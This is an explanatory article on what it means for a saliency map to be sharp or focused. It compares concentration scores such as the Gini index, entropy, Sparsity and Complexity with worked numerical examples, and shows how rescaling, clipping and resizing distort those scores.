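# Measuring how focused a saliency map is, and whether LPIPS can do it

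## What does it mean to call a saliency map sharp or focused?

A saliency map is an array that rates each pixel or region of an input by its importance to a model's output. The input is usually a photograph, the model an image classifier, and the output the classifier's score for one class, such as "dog". Software draws the array as a heatmap, often on top of the photograph, to show which parts of the picture mattered. Engineers use these maps to debug models, and medical researchers use them to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. Saliency maps are also called attribution maps, sensitivity maps and pixel attribution maps.

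Papers that introduce a new way of making saliency maps often claim that the new maps are sharper, or more focused, than the old ones. Several scores measure this, most of them by how few pixels hold most of the map's total value. LPIPS is a less obvious candidate. It measures the distance between two images using a neural network's features, and its designers fitted it to human judgements. Whether any of these scores works depends on what people mean by "sharp" and "focused", and they mean at least five different things.

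### How the maps are made

The oldest saliency method in common use is the plain gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses it to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it very close to any one image, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the score. One backward pass computes the gradient, and the value of the map at each pixel is the largest absolute gradient across the colour channels. The result looks like speckle, somewhat denser over the object than elsewhere.

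Gradients can miss an important pixel when the model's score has levelled off. Suppose a model has a single pixel, and its score climbs from 0 to 1 as the pixel goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At a pixel value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the pixel is responsible for the whole score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, fixed this with Integrated Gradients, which fades the image in from black, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by how much each pixel has changed. In the one-pixel model the average gradient is 0.5 and the change is 2, so the pixel is credited with the full score of 1. On real photographs these maps are still grainy, but the outlines of the picture show through. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, warned that the multiplication may cause these outlines, since an edge in the photograph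 can produce an edge in the map even where the gradients have none.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, repeats this about 50 times with fresh noise, and averages the maps. Much of the speckle cancels out, which leaves a smoother and more continuous highlight.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which changes the backward pass at each ReLU, a unit that passes on positive values and outputs zero otherwise. The method lets the signal through only if the unit's input and the gradient arriving from above are both positive, so what reaches the image is no longer a true gradient. The maps look rather like line drawings of the photograph. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of the method, notes that many more pixels are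 exactly zero than in the plain gradient.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the network still holds a coarse grid of features. It weights each feature by the average gradient of the class score over that feature's grid, sums the weighted features, and sets negative values to zero. In VGG, a standard classifier of the time, the grid has only 14 by 14 cells, so the map looks like one or a few soft blobs when stretched to the size of the photograph.

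LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no gradients. It cuts the image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), greys out random sets of them, and records the model's score each time. It then fits a small linear model that predicts the score from which patches are present. Every pixel in a patch receives the same value, as *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) describes, so the map is a set of flat patches with crisp borders. The default settings in that paper were 50 patches and 1,000 altered images.

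### Five properties under two words

Springenberg and colleagues claimed "sharper visualizations" for Guided Backpropagation, apparently meaning crisp, recognisable image structure. Smilkov and colleagues concluded that gradient maps can be "sharpened by two forms of smoothing". The smoothing removed speckle, and calling that sharpening would be a contradiction if sharpness meant abrupt edges. A later review, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), likewise describes the aim of SmoothGrad as "a smoother map with sharper visualizations".

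"Focused" is also used in two senses. *xAI-CV*, a recent survey by Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), praises heatmaps that are "accurately focused on the object", which refers to where the value falls. It also says that a good heatmap "focuses on a few distinct areas", which refers to how little of the image it covers. Even "concentrated" can refer to location, as when Smilkov and colleagues want an explanation of the class "monkey" to be "concentrated on the monkey rather than the spoon".

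Five properties account for nearly all of this usage:

- *Concentration* is how few pixels hold most of a map's total value, wherever those pixels lie.
- *Compactness* is how close together the high-valued pixels lie.
- *Edge sharpness* is how abruptly values change between neighbouring pixels at the borders of highlighted regions.
- *Map noise* is pixel-to-pixel variation that has no spatial structure. People who praise a map as sharp often mean that it has little of this.
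- *Localisation* is how much of a map's value falls on the object or region that someone has marked as correct.

A toy example shows how they differ. A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels shows a dog, which covers 2,000 of the 10,000 pixels, and a ball well clear of the dog. The starting map for "dog" is a tight blob, with the value 1 in a 10-by-10 square on the dog's body, well inside its outline, and 0 everywhere else. We then change the map in four ways, each time starting from the tight blob. The first change scatters its 100 bright pixels at random over the photograph. The second blurs the map by replacing each value with the average of the 5-by-5 square around it. The third adds speckle, a random amount between 0 and 0.1 at every pixel of the map. The fourth moves the whole blob onto the ball.

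| Map | Share of total value in the 100 brightest pixels (concentration) | Compactness | Largest step between side-by-side pixels at a border (edge sharpness) | Map noise | Share of total value on the dog (localisation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight blob | 100% | high | 1 | none | 100% |
| Scattered pixels | 100% | very low | 1 | high | about 20% |
| Blurred blob | about 78% | slightly lower | 0.2 | none | 100% |
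| Blob with speckle | about 18% | high | about 1 | some | about 33% |
| Blob on the ball | 100% | high | 1 | none | 0% |

(The share held by the 100 brightest pixels is a crude stand-in for concentration; proper formulas such as the Gini index use the whole range of values.)

Scattering the pixels doesn't change concentration, because the map still contains the same values. It does ruin compactness and turn a tidy shape into noise. Localisation drops only because most of the pixels land off the dog. If they had all stayed within its outline, localisation would still be 100%.

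Edge sharpness and concentration are different properties, though people treat them as the same, probably in part because blurring lowers both. The speckled map looks like a bright square blob on a faintly dusty background, because no speck is more than a tenth as bright as the original blob. But the 9,900 pixels outside the blob together hold more than four fifths of the map's total. The specks therefore greatly reduce concentration while leaving the blob's border about as abrupt as before.

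Moving the blob to the ball changes only the map's localisation. Someone who saw the map without the photograph could not tell that anything had changed.

Real methods mix these properties, so asking which of two maps is sharper may have no answer until somebody names the property. Guided Backpropagation gives fine detail and many zeros, but Selvaraju and colleagues found its maps for "cat" and "dog" nearly identical on a photograph that contained both animals. Grad-CAM picked out the right animal each time, with a blob too coarse to show the cat's stripes. (They multiplied the two maps together to get both qualities at once, and called the product Guided Grad-CAM.)

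*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) describes segmentation as the first step of LIME, done before the model is queried on altered images, so the borders in a LIME map follow the superpixels that the segmentation algorithm produces. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise in the image can change how these superpixels form, and so change which areas LIME marks as relevant. Sharp edges in a LIME map are therefore no evidence that the classifier responds to anything with an edge there.

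### Faithfulness is a separate matter

Measuring four of the five properties requires only the map, and measuring the fifth, localisation, also requires an outline of the object. None of the five involves the model, unlike faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model's output depended on.

A map can be faithful to a model and still localise the object poorly. The clearest case is a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained badly. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. A faithful map for this model has to highlight the snow, so it would localise the animal very poorly, and a compact highlight on the husky's face would misrepresent the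 model. A milder case comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, whose map for a cabbage butterfly also marked the leaf under it. They argued that surroundings can contribute to a prediction, so the share of a map's value inside a hand-drawn box is a doubtful test of the method.

A map can also look sharp while depending very little on the model. The chapter *Saliency Maps*, in Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes sanity checks by Adebayo and colleagues (2018) that test whether a method's maps are sensitive to the model and its training data. The plain gradient, which produces speckled maps, passed, while Guided Backpropagation, which produces crisp ones, failed. A method that fails behaves somewhat like an edge detector, which finds outlines in a photograph without using a classifier. The chapter adds that this work has been criticized, so it shouldn't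 be relied on alone. But Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, also conclude from it that judging maps by visual quality has encouraged methods whose striking output is independent of what the model does.

Selvaraju and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness directly. They masked patches of an image, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the changes with each method's map. Over 2,510 images, the blurry Grad-CAM maps did better than the fine-grained Guided Backpropagation maps, with a rank correlation of 0.254 compared with 0.168. Both correlations are low, and the effect of masking a patch is only a proxy for its importance to the network, since a photograph with a patch missing may be unlike anything the network saw in training.

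### Why people want a focused map

The case for focus starts with how much a reader can take in. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight. Their method, LIME, therefore penalises complex explanations, and their image examples show at most ten patches. LIME maps are concentrated by design. The researchers chose the limit of ten, so a short LIME explanation does not show that the classifier used only a few parts of the image.

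The other reason is that speckle looks like a mistake. Dots scattered over the sky and the grass seem random, so people naturally suppose that the method has malfunctioned. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the dots might be accurate, marking scattered pixels that really are central to the network's decision. But they preferred the explanation that the gradient fluctuates wildly with tiny changes to the image. To support it, they added noise too faint for a person to see and tracked the gradient at a single pixel. The gradient changed a great deal, while the network still classified the image correctly.

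That is decent evidence that the gradient at one exact point is a poor guide to importance, but it doesn't show that the smoothed map is the true one. Averaging over noisy copies describes how the network responds in a neighbourhood of the image, which is slightly different from how it responds at the image itself. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, accordingly describes SmoothGrad's attributions as clearer but slightly less precise locally.

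Some models ought to have unfocused saliency maps. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", which LIME can't explain because no patch is responsible for the tint. The classifier depends on the colour of the whole picture, so a faithful map would presumably be close to flat, and any method that highlighted only a small region would be wrong.

The preference for focused maps is an assumption, and for a long time researchers mostly checked it by looking at the maps. Smilkov and colleagues called the quantitative evaluation of maps an unsolved problem and compared methods by inspecting a random sample of 200 images. Inspection reveals little about what the network used. In Molnar's chapter, VGG-16 correctly labelled a bowl of ramen "soup bowl". SmoothGrad highlighted the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM highlighted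 the eggs and the upper part of the bowl. The network could have used either set of regions, and Molnar concedes that nobody knows which. Experiments can test whether people at least do better with the tidier map.

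## How is concentration turned into a number?

Concentration is the easiest of the five properties to measure because it can be scored from a list of pixel values alone. A map of ten pixels, which we will call the stepped map, shows how the scores work. Its values are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 20, which add up to 40. The brightest pixel holds half of the total, and the brightest two hold 70%.

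In the mid-2010s, researchers sometimes treated heatmaps as ordinary pictures when comparing them. They measured the entropy of the grey levels, which reflects how varied the brightness is, or the size of the heatmap as a compressed file. File size does pick up noise, because speckle compresses badly. Grey-level entropy is a poor measure of concentration because it barely distinguishes a perfectly flat map from one with a single bright pixel on black, which is as concentrated as a map can be. The flat map has only one grey level, so its entropy is zero, and the entropy of the single-pixel map is almost zero. Later scores avoid this problem by comparing the pixel values with the map's total, average or peak.

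### The Gini index

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, measured saliency maps with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth. The calculation takes the absolute value of every pixel and sorts the results from smallest to largest. If vₖ is the kth smallest value, V is the total and N is the number of pixels, then

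G = 1 − 2 × Σₖ (vₖ / V) × (N − k + ½) / N

The Gini index weights each pixel's share of the map's total by the pixel's brightness rank. In the stepped map, the faintest pixel has a weight of 0.95 and the brightest a weight of 0.05. The weighted shares add up to 0.2025, and the index is one minus twice that sum, or 1 − 2 × 0.2025 = 0.595. A higher index means a more concentrated map.

The index also has a graphical meaning. Start with the faintest pixel, add the others in order of brightness, and plot the share of pixels so far against the share of value so far. A flat map gives a straight diagonal line, and a concentrated map gives a curve that sags far below it. The Gini index is twice the area between the two. (The supplement by Chalasani and colleagues leaves out the doubling when it describes this curve, which would cap the index at one half. Its formula is correct.)

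The Gini index ranges from 0, when all pixels are equal, to 1 − 1/N, when one of the N pixels holds all the saliency. That maximum is 0.9 for ten pixels and 0.99998 for a map of 224 by 224, a common input size for image classifiers. If the map is pure noise, with each pixel's value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the index is about 0.33, so a moderate Gini index is weak evidence that a map is focused on anything.

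The Gini index also depends on the image. Chalasani and colleagues worked partly with images of handwritten digits, which are mostly black. Integrated Gradients gives a black pixel a score of exactly zero if it fades the image in from black, so even an ordinary network can get a high Gini index on such images. They therefore measured how much the index rose from one network to another on the same data.

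### Entropy and the effective number of pixels

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed a different formula in the same year. They divide each pixel's absolute value by the total, which gives a share pᵢ, and compute the Shannon entropy of the shares:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

They call this entropy the map's "complexity", and a lower value means a more concentrated map. It is 0 when one pixel holds all the saliency and ln N when all N pixels are equal. The stepped map has an entropy of 1.60 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms), out of a maximum of 2.30.

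Entropy in nats is hard to interpret, but its exponential is easier. A map that spreads its value evenly over m pixels has an entropy of ln m, so exp(H) gives the effective number of pixels. For the stepped map this is 4.96, so by this measure the map is about as concentrated as one that divides its value equally among five pixels and leaves the other five at zero.

The maps of the dog photograph show how sensitive this count is to faint noise. The effective number of pixels is 100 for the tight blob and rises to about 6,000 when the speckle is added. The Gini index drops from 0.99 to about 0.44.

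Averaging several maps can also raise the entropy. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with two pixels. One map has the values −1 and 0, the other has 0 and 1, and each has an entropy of zero because only one pixel is nonzero. Their average is −0.5 and 0.5, which has the highest entropy possible for two pixels. This was a problem for Bhatt and colleagues because they wanted to merge the maps of several methods into one simple map. One of their two algorithms moves each original map towards the average, one pixel at a time, and keeps only the changes that lower the entropy. It also works from the average towards each original, then picks the simplest map it has reached.

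The effective number of pixels is easy to confuse with "effective complexity", a measure by Nguyen and Martínez (2020) that *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) discusses alongside Bhatt's entropy. Effective complexity is the smallest number of important features that keeps the model's expected loss within a chosen tolerance. Computing it requires running the model, whereas exp(H) requires only the map. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* also cautions that the entropy formula is convenient to compute but may not match what people mean by complexity.

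### Shares, peaks and averages

The simplest score is the share of the map's total value that the brightest k% of pixels hold. It runs from k% for a flat map to 100%, and a higher score means a more concentrated map. In the stepped map, the top 10% is a single pixel that holds 50% of the total, and the top 20% holds 70%. The score is easy to understand without a formula, but the user has to choose k, and the score ignores how value is distributed within the top k% and within the remaining pixels.

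The ratio of the largest value to the average value needs no such choice. For the stepped map it is 20 / 4 = 5. It runs from 1 for a flat map to N when one pixel holds all the saliency. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) calls this ratio Sparsity, but first rescales the map so that its values run from 0 to 1. The score is then 1 divided by the average of the rescaled map. This raises the stepped map's score from 5 to 6.33, because the rescaling removes the faint background of ones.

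Gomez and colleagues introduced the Sparsity score to fill a gap in the usual tests of faithfulness. Those tests black out or reveal parts of a photograph in order of their saliency and record how the class score changes, so only the ranking affects the result. To show this, they took one saliency map and exaggerated its contrasts step by step without changing the order of the pixels. The map went from diffuse to tightly focused and Sparsity rose, but the faithfulness scores stayed exactly the same. They described sparsity as previously unstudied, although the Gini and entropy scores were already two years old.

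In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) needed a concentration score because Average Drop, a common measure for comparing Grad-CAM with its relatives, favours maps that highlight everything. To calculate Average Drop, the researcher multiplies the photograph by the map, so that only the highlighted parts remain, and records what percentage of the model's confidence is lost. Lower scores are better, so a map that highlights everything does very well. To show this, they built Fake-CAM, whose maps are 1 everywhere except for a 0 in the top-left corner. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15% with VGG-16, compared with 66.42% for Grad-CAM.

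To fix this, they penalised the L1 norm of the map, which is the sum of its absolute values. They call this Complexity too, and a lower value means a more concentrated map. The published equation is a plain sum, but the results are percentages, which implies that they also divided by the number of pixels and that the map's values run from 0 to 1. Complexity is then the average brightness of the map, and Fake-CAM gets 100%.

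They combine it with two other quantities in a score called ADCC:

ADCC = 3 / [1 / Coherency + 1 / (1 − Complexity) + 1 / (1 − Average Drop)]

Coherency measures how closely a photograph's saliency map correlates with a new map, computed after multiplying the photograph by the first map. ADCC is a harmonic mean of three parts and is close to zero if any one of them is, which is why Fake-CAM scores 0.01%.

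ADCC as a whole does not measure concentration. Complexity can decide the result when the other parts are nearly equal. This happened for one photograph of spaghetti carbonara, where Grad-CAM had the least complex map and the best ADCC. But across the validation set, with the ResNet-50 network, the related method Score-CAM had a better ADCC than Grad-CAM (78.14% versus 75.27%) even though its Complexity was nearly twice as high.

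For a map that runs from 0 to 1, the Complexity of Poppi and colleagues is exactly one divided by the Sparsity of Gomez and colleagues. The stepped map, once rescaled, has a Complexity of 0.158, and 1 / 0.158 is 6.33. One would therefore expect the two papers to agree about which methods make focused maps, and they don't. Both tested Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and another variant, Grad-CAM++, on a ResNet-50:

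| Method | Complexity in Poppi and colleagues (lower is more concentrated) | Sparsity in Gomez and colleagues (higher is more concentrated) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.24% | 5.28 |
| Score-CAM | 42.05% | 5.96 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 43.99% | 6.73 |

Grad-CAM is by far the most concentrated of the three in one paper and the least concentrated in the other. The difference may come from the photographs, since Gomez and colleagues used only pictures of birds, or from the rescaling, if one group subtracted the faint background of each map and the other did not. The published averages aren't enough to tell which. Either way, a result like "Grad-CAM++ is more focused than Grad-CAM" shouldn't be assumed to hold for a different set of images.

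### Two maps that the scores rank differently

Different scores can also disagree on the same pair of maps. Another ten-pixel map, called the peaked map here, has nine values of 1 and one value of 16, for a total of 25.

| Score | More concentrated means | Range for ten pixels | Stepped map | Peaked map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | higher | 0 to 0.9 | 0.595 | 0.540 |
| Entropy complexity | lower | 0 to 2.30 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
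| Effective number of pixels | lower | 1 to 10 | 4.96 | 4.24 |
| Share of the top 10% | higher | 0.1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Maximum over mean, no rescaling | higher | 1 to 10 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Sparsity (Gomez and colleagues) | higher | 1.11 to 10 | 6.33 | 10 |
| Complexity (Poppi and colleagues), map rescaled to 0–1 | lower | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.158 | 0.100 |

The stepped map is more concentrated by the Gini index, but the peaked map is more concentrated by every other score. The peaked map has more of its value in its brightest pixel (64%, compared with 50%), but the stepped map has more in its brightest two pixels (70%, compared with 68%) and its brightest three (80%, compared with 72%). The ranking therefore depends on whether one cares more about the brightest pixel or the next few. Entropy gives more weight to a single dominant pixel than the Gini index does.

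If the brightest pixel, the brightest two, the brightest three and so on always hold a larger share of the total saliency in one map than in another of the same size, the Gini index and the entropy will agree that the first map is more concentrated. Plotting each map's accumulated shares shows whether this condition holds. If the curves cross, the two measures can disagree, and neither map is simply more concentrated than the other.

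The Sparsity score gives the peaked map 10, the best possible result, although 36% of the map's value lies outside the brightest pixel. This happens because the rescaling turns all nine fainter pixels into zeros.

### Six tests for a concentration score

With this many formulas available, it would help to have some way of choosing between them that doesn't depend on which maps one happens to like. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, proposed six properties that a good measure should have. They were writing about signal processing, where a sparse signal is one in which a few numbers hold most of the energy, and that is the same idea as concentration. Four of the properties come from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on inequality, which explains some of the names. Each one amounts to a small change to a map and a rule for what the score should do:

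- *Robin Hood:* take 1 from the pixel with the value 8 and give it to the pixel with the value 2. The map should count as less concentrated.
- *Scaling:* multiply every value by 10. The score should not change.
- *Rising Tide:* add 1 to every pixel. The map should count as less concentrated.
- *Cloning:* put an identical copy of the map next to it and score the two as one map. The score should not change.
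- *Bill Gates:* raise the brightest pixel from 20 to 200. The map should count as more concentrated.
- *Babies:* add one pixel with the value 0. The map should count as more concentrated.

The table shows how the saliency scores perform. The results for the Gini index and the plain L1 norm come from Hurley and Rickard, and the others follow from the formulas.

| Score | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
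|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Entropy complexity, effective number of pixels | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Share of the top 10% | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | depends on rounding |
| Maximum over mean, no rescaling | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Sparsity (Gomez and colleagues) | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |
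| L1 norm, as printed in Poppi and colleagues | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |

Maximum over mean fails Robin Hood because moving value between two fainter pixels changes neither the maximum nor the mean. The top-10% share fails for a similar reason. The Sparsity score fails Rising Tide because its rescaling subtracts the constant added to every pixel. It also fails Babies, since adding one black pixel to the stepped map lowers the score from 6.33 to 5.5. The new pixel becomes the minimum, so rescaling no longer reduces the faint background of ones to zero. The plain L1 norm does worst, but rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 and then averaging it gives the same passes and failures as the Sparsity score.

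Entropy fails two of the six tests, Cloning and Babies, both of which change the number of pixels. Cloning the stepped map doubles its effective number of pixels from 4.96 to 9.92, and adding a black pixel doesn't change the entropy. Hurley and Rickard themselves call Cloning arguable for some purposes, and if every map in an experiment has the same number of pixels, neither test applies. Entropy is then as good as the Gini index by these standards. For maps of different sizes, entropy can be repaired by dividing the effective number of pixels by the actual number. The stepped map then scores 0.496 before and after cloning, and the repaired score passes all six tests.

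This doesn't contradict Hurley and Rickard's best-known result, that only the Gini index satisfies all six tests, because that result covers only the fifteen measures they compared. Those include two entropies that fail every test, but neither is Bhatt's. One squares the values first, and the other doesn't scale them to add up to one. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), which cites the 2009 journal version of Hurley and Rickard's paper, lists a second measure that passes, the pq-mean.

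Entropy also has other definitions. *Research on Sparsity Measures for Rotating Machinery Health Monitoring* (2022) tests a "negative entropy" that passes Cloning, so it can't be Bhatt's formula with the sign reversed. According to the paper's text, the measure passes Bill Gates but not Babies, while the table shows the reverse. Hurley and Rickard proved that any measure that passes Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning must also pass Bill Gates and Babies, so if the paper is right about the other four criteria, the measure passes all six.

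I don't think passing all six tests proves that the Gini index is the right score for saliency maps.

These criteria are based on the assumption that a score should ignore where the pixels lie, though their position may matter a good deal to someone reading a heatmap. The criteria are still an easy way to rule out some bad scores, especially those that change when the map is multiplied by a constant.

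### Reading published scores

Metrics with the same name can use different formulas. Bhatt and colleagues define "complexity" as an entropy, while Poppi and colleagues define it as an average brightness. "Sparsity" or "sparseness" can mean the Gini index or the ratio of maximum to mean. Lower scores are better for both complexity measures, and higher scores are better for both sparsity measures.

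Bhatt's entropy is also used outside images. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies it to explanations that score the words of a text, and averages the results over a dataset. It also applies it to shortened lists of the most important items, whose length varies from text to text. A longer list can have a higher entropy, so the average for these lists partly reflects their length. Comparing two methods on the same texts avoids this problem if both use the same list length for each text.

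A baseline makes the numbers easier to interpret. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) compared explanation methods for networks that predict the decade from a map of global temperatures. It treated complexity as one of five properties, used two metrics for each, and expressed every result as an improvement over a random explanation. Integrated Gradients did well on complexity, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did worse, even though SmoothGrad's inventors said that smoothing sharpens a map. The ranking may not carry over to photographs, but removing speckle, as SmoothGrad does, evidently doesn't guarantee a good concentration score.

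## Can maps of different scale, sign and resolution be compared?

Concentration scores are computed from a list of non-negative values, one per pixel. Attribution methods rarely produce such a list. The gradient for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel, and many are negative. Grad-CAM produces a small grid with no negative values. Software then combines, clips, rescales and stretches these numbers for display. Each step can change the concentration score even when the model and attribution method stay the same.

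These changes can be larger than the differences researchers are trying to measure. Chalasani and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist adversarial images, which are slightly altered to cause mistakes. Adversarial training raised the average Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps by 0.06 on handwritten digits and by 0.08 on small colour photographs. Rescaling the ten-pixel stepped map to run from 0 to 1 raises its Gini index by 0.2.

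### Colour channels and signs

Software first has to combine each pixel's red, green and blue values into one. The plain gradient method usually takes the largest absolute value, but some programs add the three values, with or without their signs. Suppose one pixel has the values 3, −2 and −1, and another has 1, 1 and 1. By the largest absolute value, the first pixel is three times as important as the second, but the signed values add up to 0 for the first and 3 for the second. The choice of method can change the order of the pixels, so it can change any score.

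The same problem comes up with text. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and an attribution method gives a value to every number in the list. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, added these values up to get one score per word, so positive and negative values partly cancelled. When they replaced a model's weights with random ones, Integrated Gradients maps changed a lot for text but kept much of their structure for images. They think the cancellation helps explain this difference.

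The next step handles the remaining negative values, which mark pixels that count against the class. Taking the absolute value treats evidence for and against the class as equally important. Taking the positive part sets negative values to zero and keeps only the evidence for the class, which can make a map look either more or less concentrated than absolute values would. In the stepped map (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 20), suppose that either the 8 or the 20 was originally negative. The Gini index with absolute values is 0.595 in both cases. With the positive part, it is 0.644 if the 8 was negative and 0.490 if the 20 was.

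Chalasani and colleagues used absolute values, as does *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025), which measures how pruning a network affects its saliency maps. Grad-CAM keeps only the positive part. Neither choice is wrong, but comparing a standard Grad-CAM map with the absolute gradient means comparing support for the class with influence of any kind, even at the same resolution.

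### Clipping, offsets and rendering

A few extreme pixels can make the rest of a heatmap look black, so software often clips the values at a high percentile, such as the 99th, reducing every value above that level to it. Clipping can only make a map less concentrated or leave it unchanged, because it lowers only the brightest pixels. Reducing the stepped map's brightest pixel from 20 to 8 lowers the Gini index from 0.595 to 0.464. If a map is so concentrated that fewer than 1% of its pixels are above zero, the 99th percentile is zero, and clipping there turns the whole map black.

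Multiplying a map by a positive constant leaves the Gini index and the entropy alone, as the Scaling test requires, but adding a constant does not. The Gini index equals the average difference between two randomly chosen pixels, divided by twice the map's mean. Adding c to every pixel leaves the differences alone but raises the mean, so as long as no value becomes negative,

new Gini index = old Gini index × mean / (mean + c)

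Even a faint uniform background lowers a map's Gini index. If the index is 0.6, adding a tenth of the map's mean to every pixel lowers it to about 0.545. That drop is nearly as large as the gain Chalasani and colleagues found from adversarial training on handwritten digits.

Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, so that the map runs from 0 to 1. The division does not change the Gini index, but the subtraction is an offset with a negative c. The stepped map has a mean of 4 and a minimum of 1, so its index rises from 0.595 to 0.595 × 4 / 3 = 0.793.

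Min-max scaling can reverse a ranking by Gini index. Before scaling, the peaked map from the previous section (nine values of 1 and one of 16) has a lower index than the stepped map, 0.540 compared with 0.595. After scaling, its index is higher, 0.9 compared with 0.793.

Min-max scaling doesn't change the Gini index of a non-negative map that already contains a zero, as Grad-CAM maps often do. It also has little effect on the absolute gradient, which has tens of thousands of values, the smallest usually very close to zero. It most affects smooth maps with low positive values everywhere. Applying the same scaling to every method is not enough to make a comparison fair, because it can raise one method's score and leave another's unchanged.

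The problem is worst for signed maps. These are often drawn with zero as mid-grey, positive values lighter and negative values darker. Take the tight blob on the dog, with 100 bright pixels out of 10,000, and suppose that half of those pixels are −1 instead of 1. With absolute values, the Gini index is 0.99 and the effective number of pixels is 100. In the grey picture, the 9,900 unimportant pixels each have a value of 0.5 and the negative pixels have a value of 0. Scoring that picture gives a Gini index of about 0.01 and an effective number of pixels of about 9,930, almost the same as for a blank map.

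Saving a map as an ordinary 8-bit image rounds its values to 256 levels, which can remove a faint background. Suppose the tight blob's 100 pixels have the value 1 and the other 9,900 have the value 0.001. This background is invisible, but it holds 9% of the map's total and raises the effective number of pixels to about 205. Rounding sets the background to zero and lowers the effective number to 100. Colour heatmaps are even less suitable for scoring, because many colour scales don't get steadily lighter as the values rise.

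The table below shows how several of these steps change the stepped map. The last row shows the effect of copying every pixel 1,024 times, which can happen when a small map is enlarged.

| Treatment | Gini index | Effective number of pixels | Share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.595 | 4.96 | 50% |
| Multiply every value by 10 | 0.595 | 4.96 | 50% |
| Clip the brightest pixel to 8 | 0.464 | 6.66 | 29% |
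| Min-max scaling | 0.793 | 2.64 | 63% |
| Draw zero as mid-grey and 20 as white | 0.099 | 9.75 | 17% |
| Copy every pixel 1,024 times | 0.595 | about 5,080 | 50% |

Scores that use only the order of the pixel values are safer, because multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant and min-max scaling all preserve that order. Clipping and rounding can create ties but don't otherwise change it. Taking absolute values can change the order completely.

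### Changing the resolution

A ResNet-50 classifier has a final grid of 7 by 7 cells for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Poppi and colleagues say the usual practice is to stretch saliency maps from such a grid to the size of the photograph. The simplest way is to copy each cell into a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

This is the Cloning test on a larger scale, so the Gini index stays the same and the entropy rises. A cell with the share p becomes 1,024 pixels, each with the share p / 1,024. Their logarithms are all lower by ln 1,024, and the shares still add up to one, so

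new entropy = old entropy + ln 1,024 = old entropy + 2 ln 32

The increase is about 6.93 nats for any map. Comparing raw entropies would therefore favour the unstretched version of the same map.

Researchers sometimes divide the entropy by its maximum, ln N, to allow for different map sizes, but this only partly solves the problem. If seven of the 49 cells share all the value equally, the normalised entropy is ln 7 / ln 49 = 0.50. After copying, it rises to (ln 7 + 6.93) / (ln 49 + 6.93) = 0.82, although the same seventh of the picture is bright. A single bright cell has a normalised entropy of 0.64 after copying. Dividing the effective number of pixels by N, the repair from the previous section, gives one seventh for the seven-cell map both before and after copying.

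Most software interpolates instead of copying, which gives smooth blobs. In bilinear interpolation, each new pixel is a weighted average of the nearest cells, so value spreads from bright cells into dark ones. A single bright cell in the middle of the grid spreads to an effective size of about 2.7 cells, and the map's Gini index falls from 0.980 to 0.958.

Interpolation also makes the scores, which are supposed to ignore position, depend partly on how close together the bright cells are. With copying, two equally bright cells have an effective size of two cells wherever they lie. Bilinear interpolation raises this to about 4.2 cells if they are side by side and 5.4 if they are far apart.

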